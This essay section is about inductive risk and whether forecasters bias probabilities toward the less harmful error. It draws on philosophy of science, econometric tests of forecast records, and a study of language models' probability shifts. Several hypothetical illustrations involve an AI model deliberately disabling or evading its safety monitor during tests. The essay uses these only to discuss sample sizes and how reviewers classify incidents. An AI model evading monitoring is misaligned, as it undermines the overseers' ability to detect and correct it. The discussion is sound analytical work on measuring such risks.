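Rudner had anticipated this reply in 1953. He argued that a scientist who determines that a probability is 25% has accepted the hypothesis that it is 25%, and so must still decide whether the evidence is good enough. Jeffrey answered that accepting hypotheses about probabilities is no more a scientist's job than accepting any others. He still considered the objection one of the strongest against his view, and conceded that such difficulties "may be fatal" to it. But he didn't think they could rescue Rudner's view that scientists accept hypotheses.

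The rejoinder is weaker against forecasters than it first appears, because a reviewer can report 25% without concluding that 25% is the correct figure. They might think a better-informed colleague would be equally likely to say 10% or 40%, which average to 25%. The reported figure already takes their doubt into account, and a proper scoring rule gives them no reason to raise or lower it.

Costs can still affect how much evidence the reviewers should collect, but not what probability they should report once they have it. The overall rate must be between 2% and 8%, and it reaches 5% if the 12 unclear tests are at least 50% likely to be deliberate. A company with a 5% threshold therefore has good reason to pay for a closer look at those tests. Companies with thresholds of 1% or 10% don't, because no finding about those tests would change what they do.

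Jeffrey admitted that his account looks nothing like ordinary science. Physics textbooks, for example, present Maxwell's equations as laws without attaching a probability to them. This mismatch is much less of a problem for forecasters, whose job is to publish probabilities.

### Judgements hidden in the evidence

Other people make decisions about data before a forecaster sees it. Douglas (2000) argues in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* that inductive risk arises at every stage of research, including the choice of method, the classification of data and the interpretation of results. Her examples come from studies of dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants.

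In 1978, toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study of liver tumours in rats given dioxin for two years. Pathologists re-examined the same slides in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency and in 1990 at the request of the paper industry, and each review produced different tumour counts. The seven pathologists in the 1990 review disagreed so often that they settled cases by majority vote. Maine relaxed its dioxin rules after their results came out.

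A pathologist who calls every borderline slide harmless will miss some cancers, which could lead to rules that are too weak, while one who calls them all cancerous will raise some false alarms, which could lead to rules that are too strict. Douglas concludes that pathologists who can foresee these consequences should take them into account, but shouldn't see cancer because they want to. In her view, values are relevant only because the pathologists might be wrong, so they matter little when the evidence leaves almost no doubt.

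Not telling the pathologists which rats had received dioxin might help. Their errors would then fall evenly on both groups and largely cancel out in the comparison. Douglas supports this precaution but points out that it couldn't fully work here, because livers from the two highest doses showed visible signs of poisoning and most of the borderline cases came from those doses. Similarly, if a company removed the model's name from each AI test record, reviewers might still recognize the newest model by its writing style or greater skill.

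The choice of statistical model matters too. Toxicologists disagree about whether there is a dose of dioxin below which it causes no cancer. Countries that assumed there is one set limits about 100 times higher than countries that assumed there isn't. The rat study couldn't settle the question because it used only 50 female rats at each dose, too few to detect a one-percentage-point increase in cancer. Similarly, if an AI model disabled its monitor in 1% of tasks, a company that ran 50 tests would have about a 60% chance of seeing no incidents. Someone would then have to decide whether the clean result was evidence that the model was safe or whether the test was too small to tell.

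Douglas argues against leaving all the value judgements to officials, because they never see most of these choices and so can't correct for them, and because scientists share the ordinary moral responsibility for errors they can foresee. Hidden choices are a serious problem for a forecaster who receives only the final count of 16 incidents. But they are a weaker reason to let costs decide the count, because the reviewers could instead publish the 4 clear cases and the 12 unclear ones separately, with a probability for each. The forecaster then wouldn't need to guess how cautious the reviewers had been.

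### Correcting for a cautious method

A forecaster can sometimes remove the effect of someone else's caution. Doctors who know that a test gives too many false positives can allow for this when they interpret a positive result. In the AI example, suppose the reviewers count every unclear case as deliberate, to be safe, but later investigations of similar cases have found that only a quarter were. The forecaster can then count 3 of the 12 unclear incidents and arrive at 3.5% again.

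In *Values and Uncertainties in Climate Prediction, Revisited*, Parker discusses the philosopher Eric Winsberg's argument that this correction is impossible for climate forecasts. Climate models reflect decades of choices by many scientists, including which processes to add and how to simplify them. Winsberg argues that social values influenced many of those choices, and that nobody could now work out how each one affects the probabilities scientists derive from the models.

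Parker replies that the argument exaggerates the influence of values, because scientists often make such choices for practical reasons. A team might add one process before another because it already has the code or because its members know more about it. The resulting probabilities can still be inaccurate, but these errors come from convenience rather than deliberate caution.

She also clarifies that defenders of Jeffrey's view can accept that values influence which evidence exists. For example, a company might run 200 tests of whether a model will evade monitoring and only 20 for some other danger because it considers the first more serious. The defenders need to show only that, given whatever evidence there is, the probability shouldn't depend on which outcome the forecaster would most regret.

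Forecasters of AI risk probably fall between the doctor and the climate scientist. They can correct for a known rule about unclear incidents, but not for every decision behind a large set of safety tests. Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019), in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, argue that research involves unavoidable trade-offs that no formal method can resolve. If so, values will still influence the evidence to some extent, and forecasters can honestly say only that they haven't added their own.

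### Turning beliefs into categories

Forecasters also have to express their beliefs in whatever form their audience uses. In *The Scientist qua Policy Advisor Makes Value Judgments*, Steele (2012) revives Rudner's conclusion on these grounds. A scientist who avoids accepting hypotheses may still have to translate complicated beliefs into standard categories, and a poor fit can mislead in either direction. Steele also strengthens Rudner's rejoinder by arguing that a person can act privately on a vague impression, but an adviser has to settle on something to tell the public.

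Suppose a regulator's form lets reviewers rate a risk only as "low" (under 5%) or "high" (5% or more). Reviewers who believe the risk is 3.5% should choose "low". If they can say only that it is between 2% and 8%, neither box fits, and they will be tempted to choose the one that would do less harm if wrong. The form creates much of this problem, and the regulator could solve it by asking for a number. Verbal categories without stated limits would make the problem worse, since readers interpret words like "unlikely" differently.

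Even a numerical form can force forecasters to round. A forecaster who believes a risk is 0.3% but can enter only whole percentages must report either 0% or 1%. Reporting 0% has the better expected score under the Brier score, but 1% does under the logarithmic score, because a report of 0% brings an infinite penalty if the event happens. An honest forecaster can therefore use the scoring rule to decide how to round, without weighing the consequences of a disaster. But the published number would differ from the forecaster's belief by 0.3 or 0.7 percentage points, which is a lot for such a small risk. Organizers who want to keep costs out of forecasts of rare events should let forecasters enter small fractions of a percent.

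### Saying less, but with more confidence

*In defence of the value free ideal* (Betz, 2013) offers another way to avoid Rudner's conclusion. Scientists who are uncertain can weaken their claims until the evidence supports them beyond reasonable doubt. They can report a range, show how the result changes under different assumptions, or say only that something is possible. Unlike Jeffrey, Betz doesn't require them to give a probability.

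In the AI example, the reviewers could report that the rate was 2% if none of the unclear shutdowns were deliberate and 8% if all of them were. This statement is true whatever the company's costs are, and it is enough for users with thresholds of 1% or 10%, who would make the same decision at either end of the range. The user with a 5% threshold learns that the decision depends on the unclear cases, but not how to treat those cases.

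Rudner's rejoinder could be raised here too, because scientists must also decide whether their description of the uncertainty is accurate enough. Betz quotes a later book by Douglas that makes this point. He replies that scientists can keep weakening a claim until it is as secure as the claim that plutonium is toxic, which policymakers accept without worrying about inductive risk. In the extreme case, scientists can admit that they don't know.

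His real-world example is the guidance that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gives its authors, which distinguishes six levels of understanding. At the lowest level, scientists should say that they understand a process poorly. At higher levels, they might give the direction of a change, its order of magnitude or a range. They give probabilities or a full distribution only at the top two levels.

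John (2015), in *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal*, disputes the example and argues that the IPCC still has to "translate" claims. In the AI example, for instance, reviewers who report 2% to 8% have assumed that they missed no deliberate shutdowns in the other 184 tests. They could widen the range to allow for this, but they would have to decide which possibilities are worth mentioning, because a range of 0% to 100% would be useless.

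Hedging is also awkward in a forecasting tournament, because an evaluator has to turn "between 2% and 8%" into a single probability before applying the Brier or logarithmic score. If an official's threshold for acting falls inside the range, they too have to supply a probability or adopt some other rule for deciding. Betz's approach works best for describing the evidence, while Jeffrey's is better for producing a forecast that people can score and act on. Reviewers could use both by publishing the range along with their best estimate of 3.5%.

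Betz wants to keep values out because he thinks democratic institutions should set a society's goals, not a handful of experts. He acknowledges the worry that officials might ignore advice that is too nuanced, and thinks it deserves more research. But he notes that the critics he cites give no detailed evidence that value-free advice does harm.

### Do people judge terrible events more likely?

A forecaster who intends to report an honest probability may still let the costs affect it. Harris, Corner and Hahn tested this in *Estimating the Probability of Negative Events* (2009). They showed participants the objective chance of an event, so that everyone had the same information, and varied how bad the event would be. When someone could control the event, participants judged it more likely if it would be extremely bad than if it would be closer to neutral.

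The researchers explained this by asymmetric loss, an idea Elke Weber had developed in *From Subjective Probabilities to Decision Weights* (1994). On this account, people who aren't sure of the exact probability shade their estimate upwards, perhaps without noticing. Fear hasn't necessarily distorted their beliefs.

Other experiments have found no such effect. In several experiments in *The Elusive Wishful Thinking Effect* (1995), Bar-Hillel and Budescu showed people two-coloured grids or jars of beads and asked how likely a random draw was to produce a particular colour. Estimates were about the same whether that colour would bring a gain or a loss. The asymmetric-loss account can accommodate this result, because a high estimate protects no one when precautions can't affect the draw. But these experiments also differed from those that found an effect in how bad the outcomes were, so the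 comparison can't show that control explains the different results.

If Harris and colleagues are right, costs are especially likely to distort forecasts of AI catastrophes, because the outcome would be extremely bad, many forecasters think people could prevent it, and nobody knows the probability precisely. However, the experiments were brief laboratory tasks in which participants could see an objective probability. They can't show how much experienced forecasters bias their answers when a proper scoring rule rewards honesty, or how much anyone should adjust a forecast of 1% or 5%.

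### What happens when language models see the costs

Researchers can test language models more thoroughly than people, because a model can answer the same question many times without remembering its earlier answers. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues used this in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (October 2026) to measure how much a model's stated probability changes when it also has to make a decision.

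The researchers took 200 cases from 20 public datasets on subjects such as loans, hospital readmissions and machine failures. In one case, a 27-year-old student had passed none of their first-year courses, and the model had to estimate the probability that they would drop out. The researchers asked for this probability five times, without mentioning any decision or costs, and averaged the answers.

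They then started a new conversation with the same facts and added a choice. For example, unnecessary support for the student might cost 100 and failing to prevent a dropout 1,000, which gives an action threshold of 9.1%. The model had to state its probability again and choose an action. Across the study, the cost ratio ranged from misses costing ten times as much as false alarms to the reverse. The researchers also presented each choice in eight ways, including as an insurance policy, a bet and an intervention that costs money whether or not it is needed. This produced 16,000 decision questions for each prompting method.

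Language models give somewhat different answers each time, so part of any change would be random. Yamin and colleagues estimated the average change that randomness alone would produce and removed it with the formula

excess change = √(average change² − random change²)

Suppose a model's answers have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points both with and without the decision. Comparing one answer with an average of five would then produce an average random change of about 4.4 points. If the observed average change was 20 points, the excess would be about 19.5 points.

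The study covered six small models with 2 billion to 12 billion parameters, three from Google's Gemma 4 family and three from Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family. The excess change was 16 to 24 percentage points when the models answered immediately, and 10 to 27 points when they reasoned step by step first, with or without a worked example. Changes of this size could easily reverse a decision. For instance, a model that moved from 5% to 21% would cross the 9.1% threshold in the student example.

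The models also often made decisions that contradicted the probabilities they had just given. When they answered immediately, between a quarter and a half of their decisions did so. This failure is separate from shifting the probability itself. A model that moved from 5% to 21% and then chose to intervene would be consistent with its new probability, even though its old one implied the opposite decision.

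These results don't show that the models were cautious. Yamin and colleagues measured the size of each change but not its direction, so the models may have raised some probabilities and lowered others for no good reason. The averages also include questions in which both errors were equally bad, so some of the change may have come from adding any decision at all. Evidence of shading would need to show that probabilities rose when misses were worse than false alarms and fell when false alarms were worse.

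### What training changed

Yamin and colleagues then trained the models on examples in which the correct answer repeated the model's own original probability and gave the action with the lowest expected cost at that probability. The examples didn't include what had happened to the student or the machine. The training could therefore make a model's answers more consistent, but it gave the model no information about whether its original probabilities were accurate.

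| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Excess change in probability, immediate answers | 16 to 24 points | 2 to 12 points |
| Decisions that contradict the stated probability, immediate answers | About 25% to 50% | Lower for every model |
| The same measure with step-by-step reasoning, three of the more capable models | 5% to 8% | Under 2% on familiar kinds of choice |

The models learned to keep their probabilities stable and to apply the costs, but these two skills carried over to new situations differently. Describing the choice in an unfamiliar way raised the excess change in the probabilities by at most 2 points, while moving to an unfamiliar subject made it two to three times as large. New subjects caused little trouble for decisions, but models that answered immediately still contradicted themselves 16% to 43% of the time when they faced an entirely new type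 of choice.

Training didn't always help. Two of the models kept their probabilities about as stable by reasoning step by step without training as they did with it. On entirely new types of choice, three of the models made worse decisions after training in step-by-step reasoning than when they reasoned without that training.

The researchers also tested whether models could tell when they didn't have enough information to decide. They removed one or both costs from half of the questions and replaced them with irrelevant details, such as how long the paperwork would take. A model should then give its probability, say which cost is missing and decline to choose. Before training, models that answered immediately were right about what was missing, or that nothing was, in only 11% to 43% of cases. After training, the smallest Gemma model reached 85% and the others at least 93%.

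Training a single model to give probabilities and make decisions made its decisions worse, so the researchers split the work. One trained model gave the probability and checked whether the question included both costs. If it did, the model passed the question to another model trained only to decide. This was the most accurate arrangement for five of the six models, with 88% to 99% of answers correct overall. It resembles Jeffrey's division of labour, except that the second model also formed its own probability before choosing.

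### From loan defaults to catastrophes

The models in this study were much smaller than the four leading AI models whose catastrophe forecasts the Forecasting Research Institute collected in September 2026. Yamin and colleagues cite earlier evaluations in which leading models made fairly coherent decisions, though their actions could still differ from their stated beliefs. The study is therefore not good evidence that the Institute's figures are off by 10 or 20 percentage points. Most of those figures were below 10% anyway. The study's cost ratios also never exceeded 10, whereas people who worry about AI catastrophes often have ratios of hundreds or thousands in mind.

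A harder problem is that the study's method depends on hiding the costs from forecasters. This is possible when asking whether a borrower will default, because the question doesn't reveal how much the bank would lose. But any person or model that reads a question about the death of more than 10% of humanity can tell how bad the outcome would be, so the forecaster always knows the stakes before giving a probability.

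Forecasting organizers can still test part of the effect. They could randomly divide a panel in two, ask one half only for the probability, and ask the other half for both the probability and a decision about whether to delay a model. If the second half gave higher probabilities when misses would do more harm and lower ones when false alarms would, this would be good evidence that they were shading their probabilities to avoid the worse error. The organizers could also ask about less dramatic events that might lead to a catastrophe, such as whether a model will switch off its monitor during a test. Forecasters could judge many of these without thinking about mass deaths, and the outcomes would be known soon enough to check the forecasts.

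## Can past errors reveal whether a forecaster was cautious or mistaken?

Most forecasters will never take part in an experiment on shading, but some have published forecasts for decades. A forecaster whose forecasts nearly all turn out too high may be bad at forecasting, or may have been avoiding the worse of two errors. Econometricians have developed methods for telling these apart and have used them mainly on forecasts of inflation and economic growth. The methods need many resolved forecasts, and even then the answer often depends on assumptions that can't be confirmed from the forecasts.

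### Why a biased record doesn't prove a mistake

Economists traditionally tested forecasters by examining their errors, meaning the outcome minus the forecast. If a forecaster uses information well, the errors should average zero, and nobody should be able to predict them from information available when the forecast was made. A forecaster whose errors average two points could have done better by adding two points to every forecast.

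*Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann, 2005) shows that this reasoning depends on squared loss, which treats errors in both directions equally. When the costs are unequal, the best forecast is biased, as with the government that plans for the 20th percentile of its AGI timeline. Researchers who apply the traditional test can therefore wrongly conclude that a forecaster is irrational.

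Tests of past errors can also miss real mistakes. Suppose an analyst overestimates AI incidents by ten a quarter out of ignorance, then subtracts ten because her employer hates false alarms. Her errors average zero, so a test for bias doesn't detect her mistake. Elliott and colleagues calculate that a bias of 3.5 standard errors, which would normally be obvious, can be almost undetectable if the loss function is asymmetric enough.

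### Estimating the costs from the errors

Their alternative reverses the usual procedure. The researcher chooses a family of loss functions, estimates the asymmetry that would make the forecaster's errors optimal, and then tests whether that one asymmetry can explain the whole record. The family is

L(e) = α × |e|^p if the forecast is too low

L(e) = (1 − α) × |e|^p if the forecast is too high

Here e is the error and α is a number between 0 and 1. The loss from forecasting too low is α / (1 − α) times the loss from forecasting too high by the same amount. p = 1 gives lin-lin loss, and p = 2 gives a squared version that economists call quad-quad.

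Suppose an analyst forecasts the number of serious AI incidents every quarter for five years, and 14 of the 20 forecasts are too high. Under lin-lin loss, the best forecast is the one that has a probability α of being too high, as Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann (2002) explain in *Estimating Loss Function Parameters*. The estimate of α is therefore the share of forecasts that were too high:

α = 14 / 20 = 0.70

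standard error = √(0.70 × 0.30 / 20) = 0.10

An α of 0.70 means that forecasting too low costs the analyst 2.3 times as much as forecasting too high. But the 95% confidence interval for α runs from about 0.50 to 0.90, so the true ratio could be anywhere from 1 to 9. An analyst with equal costs would make at least 14 of 20 errors in the same direction about 12% of the time. Halving the standard error would take 80 forecasts, or 20 years of quarterly reports.

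This estimate alone can't show whether the analyst was cautious, because every record produces some value of α. An analyst who overestimated incidents out of ignorance alone could also get 0.70. To distinguish the two, we can check whether the errors depend on something the analyst knew when making each forecast, such as whether a company had released a major AI model in the previous quarter. If the analyst had a fixed cost ratio and used this information well, the forecasts should be too high equally often with or without a recent release. The table shows three analysts whose forecasts were each too high 14 times out of 20.

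| | Too high after a major release | Too high in other quarters | Chance of a split at least this uneven if the cost ratio is fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst A | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 100% |
| Analyst B | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 14% |
| Analyst C | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 1% |

Analyst C probably overreacts to new models. No single cost ratio fits the record well, because the quarters after a release imply that forecasting too low is infinitely worse, while the other quarters imply that forecasting too high is worse. Analyst B's record looks suspicious too, but 20 forecasts aren't enough to rule out chance. Elliott and colleagues use a more general version of this comparison. They estimate α separately from each piece of information and reject rationality if the estimates differ too much.

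A rejection isn't conclusive either. Analyst C may have good reason to be more cautious after a release, if missing an incident then would do more damage. In that case, the cost ratio changed, and the analyst could have been right every time.

### One record, two opposite answers

The choice of family can also reverse the conclusion. Suppose the 14 forecasts that were too high were each off by 10 incidents, and the 6 that were too low were each off by 30. Under quad-quad loss, the simplest estimate of α is the share of the total error that came from forecasts that were too high:

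α = (14 × 10) / (14 × 10 + 6 × 30) = 140 / 320 = 0.44

Forecasting too high now seems about 1.3 times as bad for the analyst as forecasting too low, whereas lin-lin loss implied that forecasting too low was 2.3 times as bad as forecasting too high.

Records like this are likely whenever most quarters are quiet and a few are terrible. Even without deliberately biasing the forecast, an analyst who reports the mean will be slightly too high in the quiet quarters and far too low in the terrible ones. On the lognormal AGI timeline from earlier sections, a forecaster who reports the mean has a 66% chance of naming a date that is too late. Someone who assumed lin-lin loss would conclude that this forecaster considers an early forecast almost twice as bad as a late one.

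A researcher therefore needs to know which feature of their beliefs the forecasters were reporting. Elliott and colleagues point out that the Survey of Professional Forecasters, the main source of data on US economic forecasts, doesn't specify whether participants should give a mean, a median or a mode.

### What professional forecasters' errors imply

Elliott and colleagues applied quad-quad loss to the forecast records of 108 participants in that survey, each covering at least 20 quarters of US output growth. Ninety of them underpredicted growth on average, and the average gap across all participants was 0.6 percentage points a year. The traditional test found significant bias in 29 records at the 5% level, when chance alone would produce about five.

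The researchers then tested whether the forecasters had efficiently used information such as their own previous errors, repeating the test with seven sets of information. When they assumed equal costs, they rejected rationality for between 19 and 56 forecasters, depending on the set. When they allowed unequal costs, the number fell to about what chance would produce for most sets, and to seven and five for two of them.

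The asymmetry needed to explain the errors was modest. Most estimates of α were between 0.3 and 0.5, and a value of 0.4 means that overestimating growth is 1.5 times as bad as underestimating it. If the estimates had implied a ratio of 50, a mistake would have been a more believable explanation. However, Elliott and colleagues warn that the test probably has little power to detect inefficient forecasting in such short records, so passing it is weak evidence of rationality.

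Even with a good estimate of α, we wouldn't know whose costs it measured. Forecasters may worry about their clients' losses or about their own reputations. In a second survey that recorded where people worked, Elliott and colleagues rejected the joint assumption of rationality and equal costs for 6 of 15 bank forecasters, 1 of 12 in industry and none of 6 academics, using a looser 10% cutoff. This fits the idea that commercial forecasters have more reason to produce biased forecasts, but the groups are very small.

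### Testing without knowing the loss function

Patton and Timmermann (2005), in *Testable Implications of Forecast Optimality*, ask what researchers can test without estimating the loss function. They show that weaker assumptions about the loss function require stronger assumptions about how the outcomes behave. The table gives their main results for forecasts made one period ahead.

| What changes over time | Assumption about the loss | What must hold if the forecasts are optimal |
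|---|---|---|
| Only the expected outcome | It depends only on the error | Nothing known beforehand predicts the errors, though they needn't average zero |
| The expected outcome and the amount of uncertainty | It depends only on the error, and rescaling all errors rescales all losses by one common factor | Nothing known beforehand predicts whether a forecast will be too high |
| Other features too, such as skew | Same as above | No general test |

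Under the conditions in the second row, the best forecast is always the same percentile of the distribution, and the researcher doesn't need to know which one. Forecasts that are too high and too low should then occur in random order, like heads and tails from a biased coin. Suppose the analyst's 14 high forecasts all came first and the 6 low ones all came last. If the order were random, the chance of two unbroken blocks would be 2 in 38,760, or about 1 in 19,000. Steady caution can't plausibly explain such a record, so either the analyst's costs or something else changed.

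Patton and Timmermann try the approach on the survey's median inflation forecasts for 84 quarters from 1983 to 2003. The forecasts were too high by 0.35 percentage points on average, 4.7 standard errors from zero, so they were clearly not optimal under squared loss. But past errors didn't help predict errors up to 12 quarters later, and the amount of uncertainty seemed stable. The record is therefore consistent with steady caution about inflation.

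A constant mistake could also explain this result. Someone who overestimated inflation by 0.35 points every quarter because of a fixed flaw in their model would have equally unpredictable errors. The test can detect mistakes that vary with available information, but it can't distinguish a constant mistake from a constant safety margin. The main reason to doubt such a mistake is that forecasters who wanted to be right on average would have had 21 years to notice it.

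### The Federal Reserve before and after Volcker

A central bank has reason to fear some errors more than others. The staff of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, forecast inflation before each meeting on interest rates. In *Bias in Federal Reserve inflation forecasts*, Capistrán (2008) found that these forecasts tended to be too low from the end of 1968 until Paul Volcker became chairman in 1979, and too high from then until mid-1998. Earlier researchers had averaged the errors over the whole period up to 1991, and judged the forecasts unbiased because the two biases nearly cancelled out.

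The working-paper version, Capistrán Carmona (2005), puts the bias since Volcker at about half a percentage point. It estimates that underpredicting inflation was four times as bad for the Federal Reserve as overpredicting it since Volcker, but only a third as bad before. When errors were weighted this way, the tests could not reject the hypothesis that the staff used their information efficiently in both periods. When errors were weighted equally, the staff seemed to have missed information that commercial forecasters had.

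In Capistrán Carmona's model, the bank sets interest rates so that its inflation forecast matches its target. If the bank considers inflation above the target worse than inflation below it, it uses a forecast higher than the inflation it expects. This makes interest rates a little higher than they would otherwise be, and average inflation a little lower than the target. Because the forecast includes this precaution, an outsider who wants to know what the bank expects has to remove the bias first.

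Slow learning could produce a similar record. Inflation rose for much of the 1970s and fell sharply in the early 1980s, so a forecaster who always expected it to stay near its recent level would have predicted too low a rate in the first period and too high a rate in the second. Capistrán Carmona argues that learning can't easily explain how long the biases lasted or why they changed sign. Their duration is a good objection, but slow learning would produce the change of sign if inflation first rose and then fell.

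Later work weakens the case for lasting caution. Caunedo, DiCecio and colleagues (2020), in *Asymmetry, Complementarities, and State Dependence in Federal Reserve Forecasts*, allow errors to interact, so that underpredicting inflation can be worse if the staff also overpredicted growth. They find a second change when Volcker's campaign against inflation ended, after which the estimated loss from inflation errors was symmetric. Most of the asymmetry that others had found in forecasts since 1979 came from the few years when inflation was falling fast, which is also when a slow learner would have overpredicted most.

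Patton and Timmermann's later paper, *Testing Forecast Optimality under Unknown Loss* (2007), rejects the optimality of the Federal Reserve's growth forecasts if the loss depends only on the size and direction of the error. The forecasts pass if overpredicting growth is more harmful than underpredicting it, particularly when growth is low. Guler, Ng and Xiao (2014), in *Mincer-Zarnovitz Quantile and Expectile Regressions for Forecast Evaluations under Aysmmetric Loss Functions*, estimate that the bank's loss from overpredicting growth is about 1.5 times its loss from underpredicting it. They give a plausible reason why this could matter more in a slump: forecasting a false recovery could lead the bank to raise interest rates at the worst time. But letting the loss depend on more factors also makes it easier to excuse a bad forecast. To guard against this, researchers would need separate evidence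 of how much harm the errors do, which Elliott and colleagues call for collecting.

### The Weather Channel's chance of rain

A point forecast can justifiably be biased toward the less harmful error, but that reasoning doesn't justify the Weather Channel's biases, because it forecasts probabilities. People who want to stay dry can carry an umbrella at a 5% chance of rain, so the forecaster doesn't need to call it 20%.

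*Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts* (Bickel and Kim, 2008) compared 169,163 of the channel's forecasts with what happened at 42 places across the US over 14 months. When the channel gave a 20% chance of rain later the same day, it rained only 5.5% of the time. The channel made this forecast 4,930 times, so the standard error is about 0.3 percentage points and chance can't explain the gap. Across all same-day forecasts, the average stated chance was 23.2%, but rain fell 18.0% of the time.

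Guler and colleagues suggest that caution may explain this kind of "wet bias". People are angrier when rain ruins a picnic on a day forecast to be sunny than when a predicted shower never comes. Bickel and Kim's figures allow a rough check of this explanation. Raising 5.5% to 20% multiplies the odds by about 4.3. If forecasters had done this throughout, their 40% forecasts would have come true only about 13% of the time. But Bickel and Kim found that most same-day forecasts of 40% or more were accurate enough to take at face value.

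A single cost ratio therefore doesn't fit, though forecasters could have shaded only the low probabilities. Bickel and Kim suggest a more mundane cause. The channel's meteorologists changed a description, for example from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", rather than editing the probabilities directly, and software then made the smallest adjustment that fit the new description. Any probability up to 29% counted as dry, so the software seems to have treated 5% and 20% as nearly equivalent.

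The average same-day forecast was 8.6 percentage points too high from April to September, compared with 2.9 points in the colder months. This seasonal pattern is consistent with the picnic explanation, but a software tool could also perform worse in summer weather. Bickel and Kim learned about the tool from a meteorologist at the company, and without his account the forecasts might have looked like evidence of caution. Anyone who finds a bias in AI risk forecasts should likewise ask how the forecasters produced their numbers before inferring a motive.

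### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest set of resolved forecasts from people who also forecast AI catastrophe comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, including superforecasters and experts in AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. Participants tried to forecast accurately and to persuade each other. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved.

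The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* shows that both groups underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probabilities they gave to the actual outcomes on three benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

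| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score achieved on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score achieved on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score achieved on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better on these four questions, but the two groups were about equally accurate over all the resolved questions. Individual forecasters in both groups did not beat a simple rule that nothing would change or that current trends would continue. Taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy considerably.

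On climate technology, participants made the opposite error. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to capture at least 32 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did.

### What the tournament can show about shading

Participants underestimated AI progress. This is some evidence against a general habit of exaggerating anything that might make AI look dangerous, at least among these people in 2022. If they had wanted to be cautious about AI in general, they would probably have overestimated its progress, since dangerous abilities that arrive early leave less time to prepare.

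Errors in forecasting AI benchmark scores aren't much evidence about the risk forecasts. A participant who adjusted the probability of extinction out of caution had little reason to adjust a forecast about mathematics problems, because a benchmark score harms nobody. Someone could also underestimate how fast AI will improve while overestimating how likely a given level of AI is to kill people.

Applying the method of Elliott and colleagues to the four AI outcomes would be a mistake. None of the forecasts was too high, so under lin-lin loss the method would estimate α as zero with a standard error of zero. That would imply, with no uncertainty, that participants considered any overestimate of progress infinitely worse than an underestimate. The four outcomes also aren't independent, because the same rapid improvement in language models drove all of them. Unequal costs could explain the errors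 on both AI and climate only if participants had feared overestimating progress in one field and underestimating it in the other, so a simpler explanation is that they misjudged both.

The Institute also compared participants' accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. If the people with the highest risk estimates had exaggerated or reasoned carelessly about everything, they should have been less accurate in the short run, and they weren't. But this comparison can't detect a participant who forecast honestly on questions that would soon resolve and skewed only their estimates of long-run risks. The result also doesn't support the opposite suspicion, that the people with the lowest estimates were complacent.

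No long-run risk forecast from the tournament has resolved, and even if many had, shading would take a long time to detect because the events are rare. Suppose a forecaster gives each of a long series of independent harms a 1% chance while believing that the real chance is 0.1%. If none of the first 38 occurs, that is little evidence of shading, because an honest and accurate 1% forecaster would also see no harms 68% of the time. That probability would fall below 5% only after 299 questions without a harm. Weather researchers have far more data. Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011) had almost 13 million rain forecasts to work with in *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*.

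More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030. Some are about harms, including nuclear attacks and health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths, while others are about topics like research spending and energy costs. Researchers could then check whether the same people overestimate harms more than similarly rare harmless events. A difference would suggest that the severity of the outcomes had affected the forecasts, but researchers still couldn't tell whether participants had deliberately adjusted their answers or sincerely believed them. Organizers who want to grade forecasts of risks that run to 2100 sooner than that need a substitute for the outcome, such as reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other forecasters will say.

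## How can forecasts of rare AI catastrophes be scored?

Evaluators of AI catastrophe forecasts can wait decades for an outcome, or they can grade forecasters on something else and hope that the skill carries over. Smaller AI harms happen often enough to tally, but rare events produce so few outcomes that luck can affect scores more than skill does for years.

### How many questions it takes

Suppose 1% of AI deployments of a certain kind lead to serious harm. One forecaster correctly reports 1% every time, and another reports 0.1%. The logarithmic score penalizes them as follows.

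| | Penalty for reporting 1% | Penalty for reporting 0.1% | Lead of the 1% forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm occurs | 4.605 | 6.908 | 2.303 |
| No harm occurs | 0.01005 | 0.00100 | −0.00905 |

The better forecaster's average lead per question is

0.01 × 2.303 − 0.99 × 0.00905 = 0.01407

The lead varies a great deal from one question to the next. Its standard deviation is

(2.303 + 0.00905) × √(0.01 × 0.99) = 0.230

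After n independent questions, the standard error of the average lead is 0.230 / √n. For the expected lead to be two standard errors above zero, the evaluator needs

n = (2 × 0.230 / 0.01407)² ≈ 1,070

Even with that many questions, the worse forecaster would still get the better score about 2% of the time. The Brier score requires more questions, about 1,960. With only 100, there is a 37% chance that no harm occurs, and the forecaster who is wrong by a factor of ten then gets the better score under both rules.

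The calculation also assumes that the questions are independent, and questions about AI usually aren't. Suppose they come in groups of ten that depend on the same AI model, with a correlation of 0.2 between outcomes in a group. The evaluator then needs 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8 times as many questions, or about 3,000.

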